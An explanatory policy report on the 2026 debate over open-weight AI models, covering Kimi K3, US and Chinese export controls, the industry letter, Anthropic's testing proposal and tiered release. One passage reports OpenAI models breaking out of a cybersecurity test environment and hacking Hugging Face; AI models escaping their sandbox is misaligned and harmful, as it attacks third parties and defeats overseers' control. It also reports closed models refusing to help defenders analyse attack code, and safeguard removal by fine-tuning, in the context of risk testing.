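# Open-weight AI models: whether to regulate them, and by whose values

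## What open-weight models are and why their regulation is disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. (The G7 uses the term more narrowly.) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Open-weight models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks, and the best of them trail the best closed models by a few months.

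Governments disagree about how to treat open-weight models. Proposals include active support, testing before publication, restrictions on models from particular countries, and export licences. Much of the dispute concerns China, because Chinese companies built most of the open-weight models that developers now use.

### One model, from training to a modified copy

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open model in the world at the time, as the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

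A language model of this sort is a very large formula. It takes in text split into fragments called tokens, combines them with the weights, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training compares the prediction with the actual next token, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and programming technique. Developers then continue training on chosen examples so that the model follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. These safeguards are therefore part of the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

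How K3 was trained is partly unknown. NVIDIA (2026), the American chipmaker, which offers the model on its own platform, lists the training data as undisclosed. American officials also accuse Moonshot of distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training one's own model to reproduce the answers. This requires an account with the stronger model's service, but not access to its weights. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Ball's doubt carries some weight because OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to believe the opposite, but Moonshot may have distilled American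 models even if he is right.

K3's published weights fill 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Without the training data, outsiders can use and alter K3 but cannot rebuild it from scratch. K3 therefore does not qualify as "open-source AI", a stricter label that also requires the code and either the data or a full description of it. Very few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the standard definition requires. However, a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

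K3 is easy to download, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, a guide from the hosting vendor Pipeshift, advises against trying it on a workstation. Most people will therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven such providers on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware, but in Mozilla's comparison the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

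Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, provided they pass on the copyright notice and obey the law. The main restrictions apply to large companies. A business that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence for K2, the July 2025 version, required only the display of the name, so Moonshot has tightened its terms, though only to protect its own business. The K3 licence does not list forbidden uses such as weapons or surveillance.

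Suppose a law firm in Lyon wants a version of K3 that drafts French contracts. It downloads the files, rents the hardware, gathers thousands of good contracts and applies the training rule given above, starting from Moonshot's weights instead of random numbers. This further training of a finished model, to change its behaviour or skills, is called fine-tuning. The weights shift slightly, and the firm has a new model for a tiny fraction of what the original cost. It may keep the model private or post it for others, who may fine-tune it again. The licence allows all of these steps. The training procedure is the same whether the new examples are contracts or answers to requests that the original model declined.

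### What the developer of a closed model keeps

The developer of a closed model can cut off access to it after release, as the American company Anthropic did six weeks before K3's weights were released. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order, made under export-control powers, that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access returned the next day.

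Withdrawal is the most drastic of these powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also describes the routine ones. The company monitors use of Fable 5 to detect and shut down attempts to bypass its safeguards, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to study such attempts. A closed developer can then change the safeguards for every user at once.

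If the June order had applied to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and come a day after the model's release, Moonshot could have taken down its own page and closed its own service, but it could not have deleted the copies on other people's disks. At least one other Hugging Face user has posted a duplicate of the model, in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each.

### Two facts and the argument they start

Nobody can recall published weights, because people can copy and pass on the files indefinitely (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). No single company controls how people use the weights, and a licence is a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

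Both facts need some qualification in practice. A model that needs 64 accelerators runs mostly in data centres, whose owners can be found and served with court orders, so a government could make the largest models much harder to use within its borders. It could not eliminate them, and it would have little control over models small enough to run on one machine.

People on opposite sides of the dispute accept these facts but draw different conclusions from them. An incident in July 2026 shows why. During a cybersecurity test, several OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with American closed models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware and worked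 through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. No vendor could stop them, and their data stayed in-house. An attacker could have used the same model just as freely. Uren takes the episode as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models, but also expects that someone will strip the safeguards from stronger ones and misuse them.

People who worry most about misuse think a model's weights should be published only after testing, because publication cannot be reversed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which the access allowed depends on the risk found in tests. People who worry most about concentration of power see the loss of central control as the main benefit of publication. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist interviewed by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies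 and doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable tools from malicious users elsewhere. Much of the disagreement is about how much harm publication adds, which is an empirical question. The rest is about who should hold power over the technology, which testing a model cannot settle.

### Three meanings of "democratic values"

Arguments about who should hold that power often appeal to "democratic values", and the phrase covers at least three separate demands.

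One argument for open weights is that they disperse power. On this view, AI is more democratic when many people, firms and governments can run and adapt it without a supplier's permission. In *AI openness*, a commentary on its own policy primer, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies) says one benefit of open weights is that a wider community can influence how AI develops.

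Another concerns the political content of a model's answers, such as whether it will describe a government's crimes, set out an opposition's case or discuss a banned book. The separate demand for accountable rule-making is that the people who decide which models may circulate, and what content those models may produce, act under published rules that courts can review and voters can change.

K3 could meet the demand for dispersed power but fail the demand about political content. A dissident, a rival company or a foreign ministry is free to run it without asking Moonshot, if they can find the hardware. But Moonshot works under China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which, as Özcan and colleagues note, cover both open and closed models and focus on matters such as content control. If a copy of K3 running in Lyon gave an evasive answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square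 because its training followed those rules, it would fail the demand about political content, and wide distribution would spread the failure. Its users could try to retrain it, which users of a closed model cannot do.

An elected government can also fail to make rules accountably. The letter that took Fable 5 offline gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but should do so through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The company was not neutral, but its complaint is about process and would stand whatever the model's answers were like.

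### From a debate about Llama to a debate about Kimi

In 2023 and 2024, the debate over open-weight models was well ahead of what the models could do. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a composite of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Policy addressed advanced AI in general. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced models, and Britain founded an institute to test such models. Insofar as China came up in the American debate, people feared that its military would use American weights.

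In January 2025, the month in which President Trump rescinded Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the day. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models across 17 benchmarks and found the gap smallest around R1's release. Washington now had to consider American dependence on Chinese weights. In February, a summit in Paris produced a declaration endorsing open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. In August, OpenAI, which had until then championed closed models, published the weights of its GPT-OSS family.

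American officials were discussing restrictions before K3 appeared. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

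K3 came out when, according to Fortune (2026), businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of American models. Within four days, the news site Axios reported on measures to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises them as regulatory pressure, limits on government procurement and cybersecurity warnings, all short of an outright ban. Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Meanwhile, Beijing was reportedly considering its own export controls on new open-weight models.

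The first concrete step went the other way. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for the voluntary vetting of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the exemption covered American open-weight models, that a leap in capability could end it, and that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. An unpublished framework is awkward for anyone who counts public rules among democratic values.

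In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", which may overstate how settled the matter was. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported only that the government had so far put none of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. It described procurement restrictions and support for American open-weight models as the emerging alternative.

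### The leading models in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that Moonshot had published in Beijing a month earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models, with 337 points on an index that compares models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model then available to the public, has 368. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been public for two days, was the strongest American open-weight model, with 323 points.

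The models developers use most are cheaper ones, also from China. In early December, versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash held the first two places on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. OpenRouter counts only traffic through its own marketplace, so its figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

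## The case for welcoming open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. Signatories of the first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the investor Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed the next day. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, a commentary from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, described Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not signed. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) has about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

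The letter followed reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, but it mentions neither China nor Kimi. The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Programmers who gave away their code created software that now supports most of the internet and much of the US military's work, and the signatories expect published weights to do the same for AI.

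The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still conclude that prohibition is the wrong response. Anthropic agrees, and replied that it had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter is vaguer about testing. The signatories favour evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting for a harm before acting, it is hard to reconcile with their concession, since nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

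The signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or push innovation overseas. They also ask officials not to confuse distillation with theft. They describe distillation as a routine technique and say narrower legal and commercial rules can deal with anyone who unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. They don't say whether Moonshot used the technique lawfully, so CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* goes too far in reading this passage as a denial that Kimi is built on stolen material.

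### Scrutiny and competition

The letter argues for open weights on safety grounds. Intruders can breach closed models, customers can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. If the weights are public, a much larger group of researchers can examine the model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI.

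Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, explain how access to a model's weights helps people test its security. Testers of a closed model work through the company's service and may face limits on which attacks they can simulate and when. If they have the weights, they can run the model on a private machine and attack it by any method, including brute force. The results can help developers harden later versions.

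The main objection is that weights are much less informative than source code. A programmer can read code and see what it does, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls for fully open-source models. It reports that HAI's James Landay agrees with the letter's general aim but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Trivedi and Meysenburg would reply that openness is a matter of degree, and that researchers need weights, among other things, to explain a model's answers.

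The comparison with software is also weak because a person who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install better ones. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a repair that users have good reason to install. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* makes a similar distinction: community review generally makes open software more secure, whereas open weights let users remove a model's safeguards with little effort.

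The signatories argue that open weights increase competition because very few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, but many can adapt an existing one. If startups, universities and established businesses can all build on the same weights, they compete with one another and with the closed developers, and that competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications. Prices should fall, and more people should share in the gains from AI. Customers could also keep the most expensive models for problems that need them and use smaller, specialised ones elsewhere.

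The signatories worry about concentration among AI providers. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by Hrant Kostanyan of the American developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI models through APIs, which let one company's software call another's model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a handful of dominant companies could also capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep newcomers out.

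Free weights do nothing to reduce concentration in chips and data centres, however. Trivedi and Meysenburg accept this and warn against treating open models as a cure for consolidation, but they expect smaller developers to benefit from cheaper training methods and from open source, which has a record of enabling competition.

It is also unclear who will keep paying for training. According to Brookings, developers of open-weight models earn money by adapting models for particular customers, hosting them and selling agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Investors have so far put far less into these companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings points to Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of very profitable businesses, but admits the analogy is imperfect.

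### Customers' control and defenders' needs

A business that builds its work around one closed model may find it hard to switch. It sends its data to the provider, and what it learns about using the model may not apply to another. The signatories argue that a business with the weights can keep its data, test and adapt the model on its own, and run it wherever it likes. The law firm in Lyon would then keep its clients' contracts on its own machines, and would keep the version of the model it has trained on those contracts.

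Some uses require a model that runs locally. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant data centre to reply and must keep flying if the connection fails.

Even if most organisations rent the largest models from a hosting company and depend on that company instead, defenders of open weights can argue that a host is much easier to replace than a developer, because its competitors can offer exactly the same model. This seems right for most customers, although Moonshot's licence gives less freedom to large businesses that sell access to K3. *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists an open-weight contingency among the steps a company might take against losing access to its usual models.

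The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, and that defenders cannot detect or simulate those attacks without models of comparable ability. They conclude that a ban would hurt defenders, while criminals could ignore it.

The best evidence for welcoming open-weight models is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help investigate it, but an open model helped. Brookings quotes Hugging Face as saying that the closed models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

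The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle attack code, but not that everyone needs the weights of such a model. A closed developer could give vetted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic had already done something similar in April with Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and agencies used an early Mythos model to repair weaknesses in their own systems (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). But Hugging Face needed help within hours, and the June order later barred foreign defenders from using Mythos 5.

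The usual objection is that a model that helps defenders helps attackers just as much, and Anthropic thinks attackers may gain more, particularly in biology. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* replies that restricting one provider may only determine who can use a capability easily and who has to get the same result another way, without controlling the capability itself. The quality of those alternatives differs between computer security and biology, so the reply could hold for only one of them.

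### What the signatories stand to gain

Most of the signatories would profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that customers use to run downloaded models, and it would sell more if governments spent public money on computing power for startups. It also benefits from governments' wish to own their AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the term "AI sovereignty". Nvidia has also invested in Reflection, which raised $2 billion in 2025 as an American answer to DeepSeek, according to State of AI.

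Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centres where many of these models run. Software companies such as Box and Replit build products on other people's models and gain when those models get cheaper. OpenAI differs from these companies because cheap open-weight models compete with the closed ones it sells, though it has published weights of its own. Anthropic faces the same competition, so not signing the letter suits its commercial interest as well as its stated concerns.

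Self-interest does not make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check which of them are also made by people with no chips or hosting to sell.

### Openness as a democratic value

Trivedi and Meysenburg, of the Open Technology Institute at the American think tank New America, wrote in November 2024, twenty months before the industry letter. They focused on democracy rather than American leadership. They argued that policymakers had concentrated on the risks of open models and neglected what openness does for accountability and the distribution of power.

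The accountability argument starts from the premise that outsiders should be able to check certain decisions. If an agency uses a model to help decide who receives a benefit, for example, the people affected need some way to find out why the model answered as it did. Nobody can yet fully explain a model's answers, but outsiders who can see its training data may learn where a bias came from, and those who know how the developer made its design choices can hold the developer responsible for them.

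Trivedi and Meysenburg draw on the history of the internet for their argument about power. In 2008 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called the early internet "generative", meaning that people of all kinds could build unexpected things on it without permission. A few large companies later came to dominate it, and several of them now lead in AI. Trivedi and Meysenburg fear that rules concerned only with risk would keep AI under the same companies' control, and they want a market in which open models thrive alongside closed ones.

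Linux is their main example of what might be lost. When Linus Torvalds released the operating system's core in 1991, nobody could have predicted that billions of phones would run on it. They also cite OpenCellular, an open project that gives communities without mobile coverage the software and hardware designs to start their own networks. Large companies may never find these communities worth serving. On this view, open models let people define their own problems without waiting for a supplier to notice them.

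This version of the case asks for more than the industry letter does. Trivedi and Meysenburg count five attributes of openness:

- code that others can download, modify and share
- a licence that lets third parties use the model
- transparency about its inputs, meaning both weights and data sources
- transparency about the threats its developer foresees and the measures against them
- common standards that let people switch between models

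By this measure, K3 is only partly open. Trivedi and Meysenburg consider information about the training data a vital first step in tracing a bias to its source, and an official investigating K3 would lack that information.

They want governments to require transparency, offer incentives for compatible systems, and build more capacity to monitor marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and public information already allow. They oppose broad restrictions on open models, whether through export controls, licensing or wide liability for what other people do with them. In 2024 they could cite a US government review that had found no grounds for restricting weights at that time. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about K3, though the argument about power is, if anything, stronger now.

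Advocates of open models raise the strongest objection themselves: openness alone cannot make AI democratic, because power in the technology industry remains concentrated and private companies' models will not fully match public goals. They propose combining open models with other measures. One possibility is "public AI", meaning models that governments or other non-commercial bodies own and that can answer to citizens in a way private ones cannot. The Swiss consortium's model comes close to this.

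### The June 2026 order and national self-reliance

Many governments have a more immediate reason to want open weights. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the order the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

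US allies lost access along with everyone else. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, then lost access within days, according to Chatham House. On 26 June, four days before lifting the order, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American.

The episode lasted eighteen days, but the precedent matters more to a foreign government than the length. A ministry that had built its network defences on Mythos 5 would have lost them overnight, through no fault of its own and with no idea when they would return. Neither the developer nor the developer's government could have switched off a downloaded model. The general argument for self-reliance is that a state should not let essential work depend on a service that another state can end, and that running weights on its own hardware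 removes that dependence.

Governments were already worried about this before June. In February, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, observed that many countries developing their own AI were hedging against the chance that the United States would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, describes allies as tenants who use American AI on terms that companies in California set and an American president can revise at any moment.

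*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article from India, applies the same reasoning to that country, which has tense relations with China. When an Indian bank uses ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. If the bank runs a Chinese model on Indian hardware, no foreign company needs to see the queries. The article concludes that the Chinese model might be the more sovereign choice.

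Z.ai released GLM 5.2 the day after the June order and advertised that any business could run it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order. That is plausible for the marketing, but an advanced model can't be trained overnight, so the releases must already have been in preparation.

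In practice, many governments back AI projects that build on open-weight models published by others. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by a co-author of a CNAS index of such projects, counts 50 government-backed efforts to build language models outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build on an existing open-weight model, including 4 that also build from scratch, and the other 17 only build from scratch.

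Critics answer that these countries are trading one dependence for another. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former Commerce Department official Emily Weinstein compares China's open models to the cheap telecoms equipment that won Huawei customers across the developing world. An analysis in Lawfare extends the comparison, arguing that the weights are nearly free but useless without other technology, which China can also supply.

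The Indian article replies that the two dependencies differ in kind, and it is more convincing on this point. A customer can move a downloaded model to another company's machines, which is much harder to do with a telephone network. But access to machines remains a problem. Rohozinski cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China another 15%. A government with weights but no chips has more computing providers to choose from, but may still have to rent from one of them.

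### Whether the supply of weights will continue

This kind of self-reliance also depends on someone continuing to publish good open-weight models. Since 2025 the strongest have come from Chinese companies, as the Atlantic Council notes, so the supply depends heavily on the Chinese government.

The signals from China are mixed. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source. But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts a Reuters report from 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release.

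On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through APIs. That exempts the wrong kind of access for a government that wants independence. It could still rent a Chinese model by the query, which leaves the supplier in control, but might lose the right to run that model on its own machines.

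Later that month CNAS published Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, on what the draft means for countries seeking AI sovereignty. According to CNAS's summary, Chilukuri treats the proposal as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, is more definite and thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), takes the milder view that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft, which fits Thorbecke's reading better, though the controls were still only a proposal.

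The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* concludes that Chinese open models are an unreliable path to sovereignty as well. Supporters of open weights can still answer that export controls can stop the next model but cannot remove the copies that governments and companies already hold, a protection that users of Fable 5 lacked in June. Governments and companies can keep running and fine-tuning those copies, but the models will fall behind newer ones unless a developer elsewhere, such as Amazon, takes over from the Chinese companies.

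## The case for testing capable models before their weights are published

Anthropic, several research groups and at least two developers of open-weight models argue that developers should test the most capable models before anyone can download them. On this view, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. A small model that writes product descriptions would need little or no testing, while a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software would need thorough testing.

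The White House's August plan for voluntary vetting exempts open-weight models. People who worry about what models can do think these models need vetting more than closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release.

### Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026

Three days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

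Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether weights are published. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

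He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, since developers can hardly monitor published models and can't withdraw them. But barring American businesses from using such models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

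Amodei proposes three measures:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
- deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow
- require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

Only the testing rule directly affects whether a developer may publish weights. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to show whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He does not assume that open models would fail.

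He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case.

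The signatories present openness only as a possible route to safety, and they never say that it helps defenders more than attackers. They and Amodei disagree mostly about what to do while nobody knows whether it does. Amodei would require developers to test models before publishing the weights, whereas the signatories put more weight on avoiding premature restrictions.

In June, Amodei had described the testing rule in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelling it on the American aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism.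 These limits would help hold the government accountable, because a developer could check a refusal against the published grounds.

However, computing power is only a rough proxy for capability. If, as Amodei says, distillation produces strong models with much less computing power, a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The wording of his July statement, "sufficiently capable", avoids this problem but requires someone to decide which models qualify before anyone has fully tested them.

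### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an AI investor and White House technology adviser, thinks Anthropic's proposals serve the company's own interests. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means using fear of AI to obtain rules that Anthropic can easily meet and its competitors cannot.

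Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and called the idea of a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. The California transparency law that Anthropic supported exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and Anthropic has asked the federal government to require stricter tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

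The exemptions largely address the concern about small developers' costs, but they help less when an open-model developer is about to catch up with the leaders. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, calls such thresholds a "regulatory cliff". An open developer that crosses one may face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply, while a closed developer can point to its control over users. An American company in Moonshot's position would take on the full burden just as its model became a serious rival to Claude.

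Kahn defends regulation with the example of restaurants. Large chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favors regulators more than it should, because far fewer companies can afford to train a frontier model than to open a restaurant.

Some companies that publish weights also favour testing, which is better evidence against the charge. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the American developer Thinking Machines published soon after releasing two open-weight models, rejects indiscriminate release and calls safety testing a necessary part of the process. The Chinese developer Z.ai takes a similar view. Neither company would benefit from rules that favour closed models, though a company can test its own models without wanting a government to have a veto over their release.

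The AI Frontiers essay opposes most restrictions but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release and a documented decision about the results. The developer would still make that decision, whereas Amodei would let the government overrule it.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI also makes most of its money from closed models, but it has published open weights and its policy is less definite than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents the GPT-OSS models as part of an effort to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. The company's policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists "Democratization" as its first principle.

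In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that China's progress showed the need for a national framework under which the United States could "evaluate new models quickly" and manage their risks, but that it was not an argument against openness. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work.

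OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 24 July that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, and OpenAI signed the industry letter the next day, according to 杨 in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found the signature notable because OpenAI mostly offers closed models.

The letter OpenAI signed also calls for rigorous evaluation, so signing it did not commit the company to opposing tests. But OpenAI's support for testing seems weaker than Anthropic's. In Massachusetts, Anthropic had backed independent tests every six months, and OpenAI endorsed a safety bill without them.

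### How tiered release would work

Tiered release would give developers options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. Özcan and colleagues proposed one version in *Beyond the Binary*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed one in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

Tse and colleagues want to sort models first, leaving most of them alone and concentrating on those whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. A model well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation. One that matched the best closed models would go through standard tests, and one that surpassed them would also need an outside audit.

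Testers then estimate the worst case by fine-tuning a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, or editing its weights directly, and measuring what it can do. Testing only the original would reveal little about what an attacker could do after removing its safeguards. Testers also estimate the marginal risk by comparing the model with closed models and tools that people already have.

Tse and colleagues interpret the results by considering four things together: what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. They weigh these by judgement rather than by formula. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb.

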